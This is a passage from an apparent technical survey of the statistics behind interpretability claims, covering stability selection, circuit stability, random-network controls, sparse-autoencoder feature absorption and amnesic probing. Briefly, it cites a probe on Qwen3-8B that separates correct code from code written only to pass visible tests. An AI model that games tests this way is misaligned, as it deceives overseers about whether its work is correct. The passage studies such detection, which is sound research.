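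In the two-variable example, a successful correction would restore coefficients of 1 and 0, so selecting *x*₂ would again count as a false selection. But the correction depends on accurate information about the errors. If it does not account for errors that several probes share, *x*₂ keeps a positive coefficient, and more data makes its selection more certain.

Researchers can also intervene on the network instead of relying on regression. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera runs the model with and without each latent and combines the results into an e-value. This is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the latent isn't necessary, so a large value is evidence that it is. Researchers can stop collecting data at any time without invalidating the test. A version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values then controls the FDR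 no matter how the latents depend on each other. To select 100 of 32,000 latents at a target FDR of 10%, each of the 100 would need an e-value of at least 3,200. The guarantee covers whether the model needs a latent for its behaviour, but not whether the probe reads that latent or whether it carries information about the concept.

### Selections that survive resampling

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, uses repeated subsampling instead of synthetic copies. The researcher runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the features it selects in a large fraction of them. Features that fit by chance tend to drop out because they fit some halves and not others. A later version by Shah and Samworth limits the expected number of false selections under further conditions.

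Resampling changes the examples but not the correlations between features, so a systematic mistake recurs in every half-sample. In the two-variable example, the bystander *x*₂ would be among the most stable features with enough data.

Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) show in *2D Stability Selection* how often this can happen even with exact features. They simulated 100 examples with 1,000 features, of which one had a strong effect and four had weak effects. Ten irrelevant features were correlated with these five in a way that violated the irrepresentable condition, with a total of 1.153, above the limit of 1. Across 100 random halves of the data, the lasso selected the ten irrelevant features 47% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the four weak relevant features.

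To fix this, they also perturb the features. At each of several noise levels, starting from zero, they draw random halves of the data, add independent noise to every feature value and run the lasso. They then rank the features by their selection frequency, averaged over the noise levels, and cut the list at its largest gap. In the simulation, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowered the average selection frequency of the ten irrelevant features to 9%. The weak relevant features stayed between 54% and 62% up to a standard deviation of 0.4, but at a standard deviation of 3 the lasso almost never selected them either.

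The method works because, on average, added noise acts like a penalty on squared coefficients, just as measurement error does. Each fit is therefore roughly an elastic net, which has a different condition for selecting the right features. Nouraie and colleagues found that an elastic net without added noise excluded the irrelevant features just as well, and they concluded that the penalty is responsible rather than the randomness.

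The penalty helps only with some patterns of correlation. Suppose *t* = 5*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, where the three true features are uncorrelated, and an irrelevant feature *x*₄ has correlations of −0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 with them. The total in the irrepresentable condition is 1.1, so the plain lasso can't exclude *x*₄ without losing a true feature. With *λ* = 0.9 and a noise variance of 1, the penalised fit selects exactly the three true features. This works because the contributions to *x*₄'s covariance with *t* partly cancel, so that covariance is only 0.7, compared with 1 for each of the two weaker true features.

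But in the earlier case with *t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, the two correlations of 0.6 add instead of cancelling. The irrelevant feature therefore has a covariance of 1.2 with the outcome, more than either true feature, and no combination of *λ* and noise gives the correct pair.

Nouraie and colleagues mention handling measurement error as a secondary use of added noise. Adding the same amount of noise to every feature harms the well-measured ones more, which makes the comparison fairer. In the two-variable example, adding noise with a variance of 1 to both recorded features is just enough for the true cause to enter the lasso before the bystander, if the software rescales the features. The researcher wouldn't know that this was the right amount.

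### Judging subspaces instead of single features

Stability selection can also reject a feature that matters. If two features are nearly identical, the lasso may select one in half of the samples and the other in the rest, which statisticians call vote splitting. Neither feature then looks stable, even though the lasso found the same signal every time.

In *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025) argue that ordinary error counts are also misleading when features are highly correlated. Selecting a near-copy of a true feature instead of the feature itself counts as one false selection and one missed feature, the same as selecting pure noise. They propose comparing subspaces instead. The subspace of a set of features contains every weighted sum of those features on the data.

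Their measure of true discoveries is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the selected subspace and the true one. The false positive error is the number of selected features minus this sum, and the false negative error is the number of true features minus the same sum. For one selected feature and one true feature, the sum is their squared correlation. The table applies these definitions to some of the earlier cases.

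| True features | Selected features | False positive error | False negative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | A copy with correlation 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *x*₁ | A feature with correlation 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | *x*₃, with correlation 0.6 to each | 0.28 | 1.28 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that a redundant extra feature still counts as a full error. If *x*₁ and *x*₃ are the true features, and *x*₂ and *x*₄ are their near-copies, a method shouldn't put all four in one model. The procedure by Zhang and colleagues aims to return four interchangeable pairs, {*x*₁, *x*₃}, {*x*₁, *x*₄}, {*x*₂, *x*₃} and {*x*₂, *x*₄}. It measures how well the subspace spanned by a set of features matches the subspaces selected in the subsamples. In their simulations, it had the lowest prediction error and false positive error among the versions of stability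 selection they compared. On gene expression data, its predictions were similar or better, and it selected larger sets of features. *Split Group Knockoffs* takes a related approach and controls the share of false *groups* of variables.

This makes sense for a dictionary with several near-copies of one latent, where it hardly matters which copy is selected. It is riskier when features are correlated in the data but differ in meaning. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.85, so selecting text probability instead of truth would count as only 0.28 of a false positive. But the two aren't interchangeable, because adding "not" to the statements reversed their correlation.

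### How stable are findings about real networks?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this for circuits rather than probes. A circuit is a small set of connections inside a network that seems to produce a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers measure or estimate the effect of replacing the signal on each connection with its value on an altered prompt. They average the effects over a dataset and keep the most important connections. Selecting connections this way is much like selecting latents.

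They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks, such as completing a sentence with a year later than the one mentioned. For each task, they created 100 new datasets by resampling the original with replacement and repeated the circuit search on each one. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The index averaged 0.561 across all models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this score share about 72% of their connections.

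Freshly generated datasets gave a higher average of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues take this to suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the exact list of connections. But a fresh dataset should contain as much sampling noise as a resampled one of the same size, so the gap between their averages is hard to explain. The average for paraphrases also leaves out one of the three tasks.

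The choice of method mattered even more. On the year task with the instruction-tuned Llama model, two reasonable settings produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections, only three of which were shared (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%.

Part of the instability comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied from prompt to prompt, often with a standard deviation of about half its average. With the fast approximation that researchers normally use, the standard deviation rose above the average. Because of this variation, small changes in the data can push a connection across the cut-off.

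Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Researchers could apply the same test to a list of latents, repeating every step that uses the data on each resampled dataset. The study covers only one family of methods for finding circuits, so its numbers don't apply directly to sparse probes.

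### Random networks as a control

A stable finding can still have little to do with what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, without a correction for multiple testing, found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions.

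The paper repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Many of the correlations between its activations and the sentiment of 300 film reviews were significant at the 5% level. A correction for multiple testing should remove these correlations, but a probe on the same kind of activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. The probe's result is harder to dismiss as chance, because a random network still passes on information about the words in its input.

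The proposed control is to run the whole analysis on many random versions of the network. If *B* is the number of random networks, the *p*-value is

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

Twenty random networks can be enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 0.048. In the paper, the control was tried on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

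| Task and model | Result against simple guessing | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160M | Even the initial word embeddings are much better | The final layers are clearly better |

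In the coordinates task, the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors the model first uses to represent each token. These already explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. The control therefore separates what the later layers add from what the embeddings already contain. Failing it means only that training didn't make the information detectably easier to read, so the information may still be present.

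*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests controls that take less compute, such as shuffling the labels, randomising only some of the layers, or applying a random rotation to the activations. A rotation is especially useful for sparse selection because it replaces single neurons with arbitrary mixtures of neurons without changing the predictions of a linear probe with a penalty on squared weights. If a short list of these mixtures predicts the concept as well as a short list of neurons, the neurons have no special role. For SAE latents, a full control would require training a new SAE on each random network and counting how many latents the method selects. Enkhbayar reports no such comparison for the 129 sentiment latents.

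Even a finding that passes every control may not be the only explanation that fits the data. In one example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a system copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal variables, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only *A*, one with only *B* and one with both all reproduce the output perfectly. No amount of ordinary data can distinguish them, but an intervention can. Setting *A* to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the circuit with only *B*. The same test on *B* rules out the circuit with only *A*.

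## Why do the guarantees fail for learned features?

Knockoffs, stability selection and corrections for measurement error all treat the candidate features as given, but SAE latents are themselves estimates. Computing them involves a separate selection problem, which is easy to confuse with selecting features for a sparse probe.

### Coding an activation and predicting a label

Researchers can use the lasso for two problems. The coding problem is to find a few latents whose directions add up to one activation, and the label problem is to find a few latents whose values predict a label across many statements. The irrepresentable condition has the same mathematical form in both, but it applies to the latents' directions in the coding problem and to their values across statements in the label problem.

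| | Coding problem | Label problem |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One activation | The labels of many statements |
| Candidates | Directions in the dictionary | Values of the latents on each statement |
| Number of observations | Coordinates of the activation | Labelled statements |
| Source of trouble | Two directions at a small angle | Two latents active on the same statements |

In an earlier case, an irrelevant feature had a correlation of 0.6 with each of two true features, so the condition failed. Suppose these three features are latents with perpendicular directions. Coding is then trivial, because projecting an activation onto each direction gives the exact amount of each latent. But if the latents' values have the same correlations across statements, a lasso that predicts the label from those values still selects the irrelevant latent.

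The reverse can happen too. Suppose the first two directions are perpendicular and the third has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each of them. If an activation is the sum of the first two directions, the lasso also uses the third, for the same reason as before. Yet if the three latents are present on unrelated sets of statements, anyone who knew their true amounts could easily find the ones that predict the label.

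Collecting more labelled statements helps only with the label problem. In the coding problem, the observations are the activation's coordinates, and the network fixes their number. A researcher coding one activation of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 observations and can't collect more.

Mistakes in coding become measurement error in the label problem. With *λ* = 0.1, the lasso codes the activation above as 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07 instead of 1, 1 and 0. The error in the third latent is differential because it depends on how much of the other two is present.

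### Do overcomplete dictionaries rule out recovery?

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than the activation has coordinates. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) treats an SAE as a fast approximation to the lasso, with an encoder that estimates the solution to the coding problem in one step. The paper states that overcomplete language-model dictionaries "necessarily" violate the irrepresentable condition.

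This claim is not true of all overcomplete dictionaries. The pentagon from Elhage and colleagues has five directions in two dimensions. When only one feature is active, the total for any other feature is the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is at most 0.81 in absolute value. The condition therefore holds for each of the five features on its own.

Larger dictionaries can satisfy it as well if their directions are distinct enough. Let *μ* be the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two of its directions. With *k* active latents, the total for an inactive one is at most *kμ* / (1 − (*k* − 1)*μ*), as long as the denominator is positive. The condition therefore holds for every possible set of *k* latents if

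*k* < (1 + 1/*μ*) / 2

Compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, is built on results of this kind. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as showing that exact recovery is possible when the codes are sparse enough and the directions distinct enough.

The largest dictionary that Chaudhry and colleagues trained has 131,072 directions for the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B. A dictionary of this size must have a coherence of at least 0.015, a geometric limit called the Welch bound. At that limit, the formula would guarantee recovery with up to 33 active latents. The trained dictionaries had much higher coherence. With about 32 active latents, it was 1.000 for a standard SAE and 0.585 for the type that Chaudhry and colleagues propose. The formula guarantees recovery with only one active latent at 0.585 and with none at 1.000.

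Near-copies alone can violate the condition. Suppose two perpendicular latents are active, and an inactive one has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the first and 0.05 with the second. The total is 1.04, which exceeds 1, so the lasso can't reliably exclude the copy. The statement by Chaudhry and colleagues is therefore probably right about many learned dictionaries, but because of the dictionaries' coherence rather than their size.

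Their own synthetic test supports this reading. They generated activations with 256 coordinates from 1,024 directions, 16 of them active at a time, and added a shared component to control how similar the directions were. Without the shared component, all the SAE types worked reasonably well, even though the dictionary was still four times overcomplete. A rough calculation suggests that the irrepresentable condition holds for about 90% of activations when the directions are random and in these proportions. When the typical cosine similarity between directions was 0.9, training largely failed, and many latents were dead, meaning they never became active.

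The table compares two types of SAE. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The proposed type, AEN-SAE, adds a penalty on squared values to the usual penalty on absolute values, which it weakens for latents that are often active.

| Data | Active latents, about | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, AEN-SAE | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN-SAE |
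|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, similarity 0.9 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |

These results provide little evidence about the lasso's condition itself, since TopK has no penalty on absolute values and fails anyway. They also don't show whether the latents that survived were the right ones. Chaudhry and colleagues trained every model without the extra loss that researchers normally use to revive dead latents, so the figures for TopK are probably worse than they would be in practice.

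An encoder can get the code wrong even with a good dictionary. Choi and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic activations with 768 coordinates and about 60 active latents. With 3,072 true directions, a standard SAE learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but its latent values had an average correlation of only 0.83 with the true amounts. Keeping the dictionary and solving the coding problem separately for each activation raised the correlation to 0.98. With 12,288 true directions, the standard SAE's dictionary was poor (a similarity of 0.37), and better coding hardly helped.

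The proposed method, ConSDL, drops the encoder. It codes each activation with a lasso, re-estimates the selected amounts without the penalty, and then updates the dictionary, with an extra penalty on similar directions that are active together. It recovered the true dictionary and amounts almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those with 16 times as many directions as coordinates. Overcompleteness therefore doesn't prevent recovery when the directions are random and the latents are active independently of each other, but real concepts often aren't independent.

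### When a general latent stays silent

Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions of length one. Whenever the "short" latent is active, the word also starts with S. If both latents are active at strength 1, the penalty on absolute values is 2. The SAE can lower this penalty to 1.41 by tilting the "short" latent's direction until it lies midway between the two original directions. The "short" latent alone, at a strength of 1.41, then reproduces the activation exactly, and the starts-with-S latent can stay at zero.

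Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied this behaviour, called feature absorption. The general latent ends up detecting "starts with S, except for *short*". *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that does not activate on "Lily" because another latent detects that name. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a latent for numerical quantities may stop responding to dates and percentages once those have their own latents.

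Absorption creates measurement error if a researcher treats the general latent as a measure of the general concept. Suppose half the words in a dataset start with S. The general latent is 1 on 70% of these, and three specific latents are each 1 on another 10%. The error in the general latent is then

−(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃)

where *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the specific latents. Because the error is made up entirely of other candidate features, it is differential. Corrections that assume classical error would make it worse. Classical error always increases a feature's variance, but absorption here lowers it from 0.25 to 0.23, so subtracting an error variance would move it further from the truth.

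The label "starts with S" equals the sum of the general latent and the three specific ones, so a regression with enough data gives all four a coefficient of 1. A sparse probe limited to one latent misses 30% of the words that start with S, while a probe with four makes no mistakes. A reader of the list of four might conclude that the network treats "short" as a special case, when the specific latents exist only to cover words that the general one misses. Knockoffs wouldn't remove the specific latents, since each adds information that the general latent lacks.

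The number of selected latents also depends on the amount of data. With the earlier cut-off of four standard errors, about 300 labelled words are enough to detect each of the three specific latents. If 100 specific latents shared the absorbed words equally, detecting each would take about 11,000 words. A researcher with 1,000 words would then select one latent, while one with 100,000 words would select 101.

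First letters are a convenient test because nobody disputes the labels. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the procedure that Chanin and colleagues introduced and that SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, later adapted:

1. Train a logistic regression on activations to predict a word's first letter.
2. Find the main latents for each letter. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), SAEBench does this with *k*-sparse probing and allows for concepts that the SAE has split over several latents.
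3. Collect the test words on which the main latents fail but the logistic regression is right.
4. Look for another active latent that points in a similar direction to the logistic regression's weights and accounts for much of its readout. If there is one, count the word as absorbed.

Chanin and colleagues used ablation in the last step. SAEBench instead measures each latent's contribution to the readout, which works more consistently across layers. Both versions use the dense probe as the standard, so they can't detect absorption for a concept that lacks a reliable probe.

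Absorption gets worse as SAEs are made sparser. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) cites the SAEBench results as evidence that SAEs with few active latents have higher absorption scores. This creates a trade-off for anyone who wants short lists, because encoding each activation with fewer latents can increase the number of latents needed for a concept.

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones, so that the small ones have to represent general concepts without help from specific latents. But latents can also stop activating for other reasons. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that are active on a prompt but become inactive when someone adds an adjective to it. If absorption were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs should behave differently from other SAEs, but they show broadly the same trends. Interference between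 overlapping directions also seems too weak to explain the losses.

Two related problems change the support without leaving holes. An SAE may split punctuation into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with no latent for punctuation in general. It may also learn a single latent for "red triangle" instead of separate ones for "red" and "triangle". If a dictionary has one latent for every combination of five colours and four shapes, a probe for "red" needs four latents and a probe for "triangle" needs five, even though a single direction could represent each concept.

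### Another training run, another dictionary

The support of a concept is defined only relative to a dictionary. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a probe for cats needs one latent if the dictionary contains "cat" and "car", but two if it contains "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". This matters because SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that changing only the random initialization of a transcoder can replace most of its latents.

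*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that even a perfectly stable dictionary wouldn't be enough, by proving that for some dictionaries, two different encoders reconstruct the activations equally well but activate different latents. For example, a dictionary might contain four directions in a plane, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. An encoder that may use two latents at a time can write almost any point in the plane with any pair of them, so the dictionary alone doesn't determine the code.

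They measured the problem by training SAEs with different random seeds on activations from Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time. They matched each latent to its most similar counterpart in the other run, then compared the latents' directions and which latents were active on the same text. For TopK, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. The overlap between active latents (the number in common divided by the number active in either run) was 0.40, so only about 23 of the 40 active latents had their counterpart active in the other run.

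Allowing latents to take negative values raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of 40. A more powerful encoder, which refines its code in several steps, gave nearly perfect agreement on the simpler of two synthetic datasets but only 0.38 on Pythia. Its reconstruction error on Pythia was nevertheless the lowest of all, so low reconstruction error is no evidence that another run would select the same latents.

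Choi and colleagues ran a broader comparison of seven methods on two vision models and two language models, with three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and three random seeds. Averaged over these settings, ConSDL's matched directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and its matched latents' values had a correlation of 0.78. The averages for the six types of SAE were about 0.71 and 0.57. But ConSDL's gains over the best competitor on each measure were only 1.9% for cosine similarity and 13.3% for correlation. All four networks were small, and Choi and colleagues don't claim that the gains carry over to models with billions of parameters.

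Duplicate latents can inflate such scores. On the vision model CLIP, the full ConSDL method reached a cosine similarity of 0.78 with one duplicate. Without the penalty on similar directions, it reached 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates.

Greater consistency didn't make concepts easier to find with few latents. On the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, ConSDL's best single latent had an average AUC of 0.73 on Pythia-160M, the same as the best competing methods. With five latents it reached 0.78, slightly below the best score of 0.80.

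Features that are consistent across seeds can also change with dictionary size. In one CLIP example, a small ConSDL dictionary had a latent for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large had six latents with similar directions, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. A finding that one latent represents golden retrievers would be reproducible with the smaller dictionary but false with the larger one.

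### What would make a dictionary unique?

Several recent theorems give conditions under which activations determine the dictionary. They use sparsity to choose between dictionaries that fit the activations equally well. If cats and cars usually appear in different texts, a dictionary with separate "cat" and "car" latents needs one latent for most of these texts, while a dictionary with a combined latent needs two. If cats and cars always appeared together, the combined latent would be the sparser choice. Each theorem therefore has to assume limits on how features occur together.

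*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every activation is a sum of non-negative amounts of a small, bounded number of features. The features must be clearly present when they are active, and their directions must be almost perpendicular. They must also occur together so rarely that, among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of features. Under these conditions, there is one minimal dictionary. Any other dictionary that meets the conditions either matches it, apart from order and scale, or splits its features into several parts.

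The limit on co-occurrence is very strict, since 1/√*n* is about 0.8% with 16,384 features. "Starts with S" is present on 100% of the activations that contain "short", so the theorem excludes the nested concepts that lead to absorption. It also excludes common features, because a feature present in 5% of texts accompanies every other feature 5% of the time, even if it is unrelated to them.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their training algorithm finds all the features under further conditions, such as random directions and a wide enough SAE. In a simulation with 256 features, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√*n*, or about 6%. The limit on co-occurrence therefore seems to affect training as well as the proof.

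In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how recovery fails when several features are active at once. They study a simplified SAE with the same weights in its encoder and decoder. In one example, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. If the true amounts are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No encoder could do better without further information, because the activation contains only the difference between the second and third amounts.

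In another example, the three directions form a triangle and the true amounts are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Amounts of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have reproduced the activation exactly, so this time the encoder adds a further error. Cui and colleagues prove that their SAE recovers the features if the features are so rare that an activation almost never contains more than one.

Nelson and colleagues ask only whether two training runs agree. They assume that both SAEs reconstruct every activation well, that combinations of latents that occur in the data are close to perpendicular, and that the latents appear in sufficiently varied combinations and amounts. Under these assumptions, the two dictionaries and their codes match approximately, apart from order and sign, and the mismatch vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. But the error is far from zero in practice.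 For TopK on Pythia-160M, it was 0.17 with activations scaled to length one.

Agreement between runs doesn't mean that either run is right. One assumption is that, for every latent, some pair of activations shares only that latent. An SAE that activates both "starts with S" and "short" on the word "short" violates this, because any two activations that share "short" also share "starts with S". An SAE with absorption can satisfy the assumption, so the theorem could guarantee that every run learns the same absorbed latents. In the synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, agreement between runs did accompany recovery of the truth (a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for the latents' values), but those tests had no nested concepts.

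In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) examine the more basic question of when a network's activations are linear in the true underlying variables. They study networks trained to classify, and assume that the log-odds between classes are weighted sums of these variables. If the activation has enough dimensions for all the combinations of variables that affect the labels, the part of it that affects the best possible classifier's output is linear in the variables, but if it has too few, the best solution is generally nonlinear. A language model that predicts one of 100,000 tokens from an activation with 4,096 coordinates may well have too few.

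In the linear case, sparsity can separate the individual variables. If at most *k* of them are active at a time, and no nonzero combination of 2*k* or fewer cancels out in the activation, each activation has exactly one *k*-sparse code. These conditions don't guarantee that the lasso or an SAE encoder will find that code.

### Accurate probes on random features

Probes can beat chance even on BERT with random weights, and they can be almost perfect on a wide enough random network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) draws on a classical result about random features. If an untrained network is wide enough, meaning it computes enough random nonlinear functions of its input, a weighted sum of those functions can closely approximate any sufficiently smooth function of that input.

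They demonstrated it with two hidden variables, which they passed through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small neural network. Even when this network had random weights, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly at widths of about 100 or more. A trained network did no better on this test, although its activations had a very different structure. Most of their variance was linear in the two variables, while the random network's activations formed a curved surface.

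Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests to tell these cases apart:

- **Reverse predictivity** swaps the regression around and measures how much of the activations' variance the concepts explain.
- **Spectral concentration** measures how well the concepts explain the directions in which the activations vary most, counting each direction equally.
- **Transfer** measures whether a probe trained on one kind of input works on another.

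In the simulation, at a width of 1,024, the concepts explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without it, and about 20% in the random one. Probes were essentially perfect on all three.

They then tested DINOv3, a vision model, on computer-drawn scenes with known positions of people and animals. Each layout came in two visual styles. They compared DINOv3 with a model that had the same architecture but random weights. The transfer figures use averages over image patches, while the other figures use the model's summary vector for the whole image.

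| Test | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in positions that a probe explains | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Variance in activations that positions explain | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| The same, for the top 32 components, equally weighted | 0.17 | about 0.02 |
| Correlation of readout with position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of readout with position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The gap in the first row is partly due to the probe's penalty. With a penalty tuned to each network, the random network's score rose to 0.66. The trained network's activations clearly reflect the positions more than the random network's do, but most of the variance in its activations is unrelated to the positions. Results on photographs of faces were similar. On two of three standard benchmarks, though, probes did better on the trained network than on the random one, while the trained network scored lower on reverse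 predictivity, so the two tests don't always rank the networks in the same order.

A low score on reverse predictivity is weak evidence against any single feature. In a network with 1,000 perpendicular features of equal strength, each explains only 0.1% of the variance, even though the representation is perfectly linear. Kutluozen and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing the score by the highest value any linear feature could reach in that network, which gives 100% in this example. But if one feature has 100 times the variance of the others, a typical feature's corrected score drops to 1%. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the test undervalues sparse features, weak features and features in superposition, which SAEs are meant to find.

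The result also applies less directly to a concept like truth. Moving a person slightly in a picture changes the pixels only slightly, but replacing one word can make a true statement false. Random features would therefore probably need an enormous width to capture truth. Even in the picture experiment, the random network did much worse on the small animals than on the larger people.

Apart from the small network in the simulation, these experiments used only vision models, and the probes could use every coordinate. A *k*-sparse probe has less freedom to combine random features into a concept, so it should be less likely to succeed by chance with only a handful of neurons. Using SAE latents instead of neurons could make chance success more likely again, because an SAE trained on a random network would give the probe thousands of new features to choose from, all fitted to that network's activations.

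## Does the model use the features the probe reads?

Even a correct list of the features a probe reads doesn't show that the network uses them. To test whether it does, researchers use ablation, which means they remove a feature from the activations, run the rest of the network and check whether its behaviour changes.

### Two measurements

To ablate a set of latents, a researcher subtracts their contributions from the activation at one layer,

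*h*′ = *h* − *f*₁*d*₁ − *f*₂*d*₂ − …

with one term for each latent in the set, and lets the network continue from *h*′. The effect on a linear probe is simple arithmetic, because the readout falls by exactly what the ablated latents contributed to it. The effect on behaviour isn't predictable in this way, because the later layers are nonlinear. Somebody has to run them.

Either measurement can mislead on its own. In the invented truth example, a researcher who looked only at the readout would think the model uses familiarity. One who looked only at the answers might think the probe had found a general habit of answering "True".

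The readout also shows whether the ablation removed the probe's signal. Tiwari and colleagues describe a case where it didn't, using a probe on the language model Qwen3-8B that separates correct code from code written only to pass the visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction kept 26% of the probe's margin, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Ablating 50 selected latents changed 33% of the probe's classifications when it read the reconstruction, but only 2% when it read the real activation. If the model's behaviour had stayed the same after such an ablation, that would have been weak evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe reads, because most of the signal was still there.

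### Amnesic probing

The approach goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (2020), in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed whole concepts instead of latents to find out which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. Like Kumar and colleagues later, they used INLP, which means they repeatedly trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the probe's directions. They stopped when a new probe did no better than guessing the most common class.

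Deleting directions can harm a network regardless of what they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows their results as percentages. Before any deletion, BERT got 94% of the words right, because in these runs its input included the words it had to predict.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
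|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The main finding of Elazar and colleagues was that the correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and how much the model depends on that property was close to zero. With six properties this is weak evidence, since even a correlation of 0.7 wouldn't have been statistically significant. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing. A probe found phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet deleting this information did no harm. But when they hid the words from BERT, deleting the information about phrase starts and ends lowered its accuracy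 by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, so whether BERT uses a property depends on the task.

Later work criticised the removal step. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two of the three properties, random deletion did more damage than INLP, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses those properties.

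They then tried two more selective methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the others. LEACE provably removes all the information about the property that a linear probe could use. Both did clearly more damage than random deletion for all three properties, but the estimated importance of grammatical relations fell from about 85 percentage points with INLP to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. These results strengthened the evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations, though the estimate of how much it uses them still depended on the method.

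Kumar and colleagues found that probes put weight on features other than the concept, which is another reason to expect removal to delete more than the concept. Removal can also be incomplete. INLP deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can make the property readable again. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about broad parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy.

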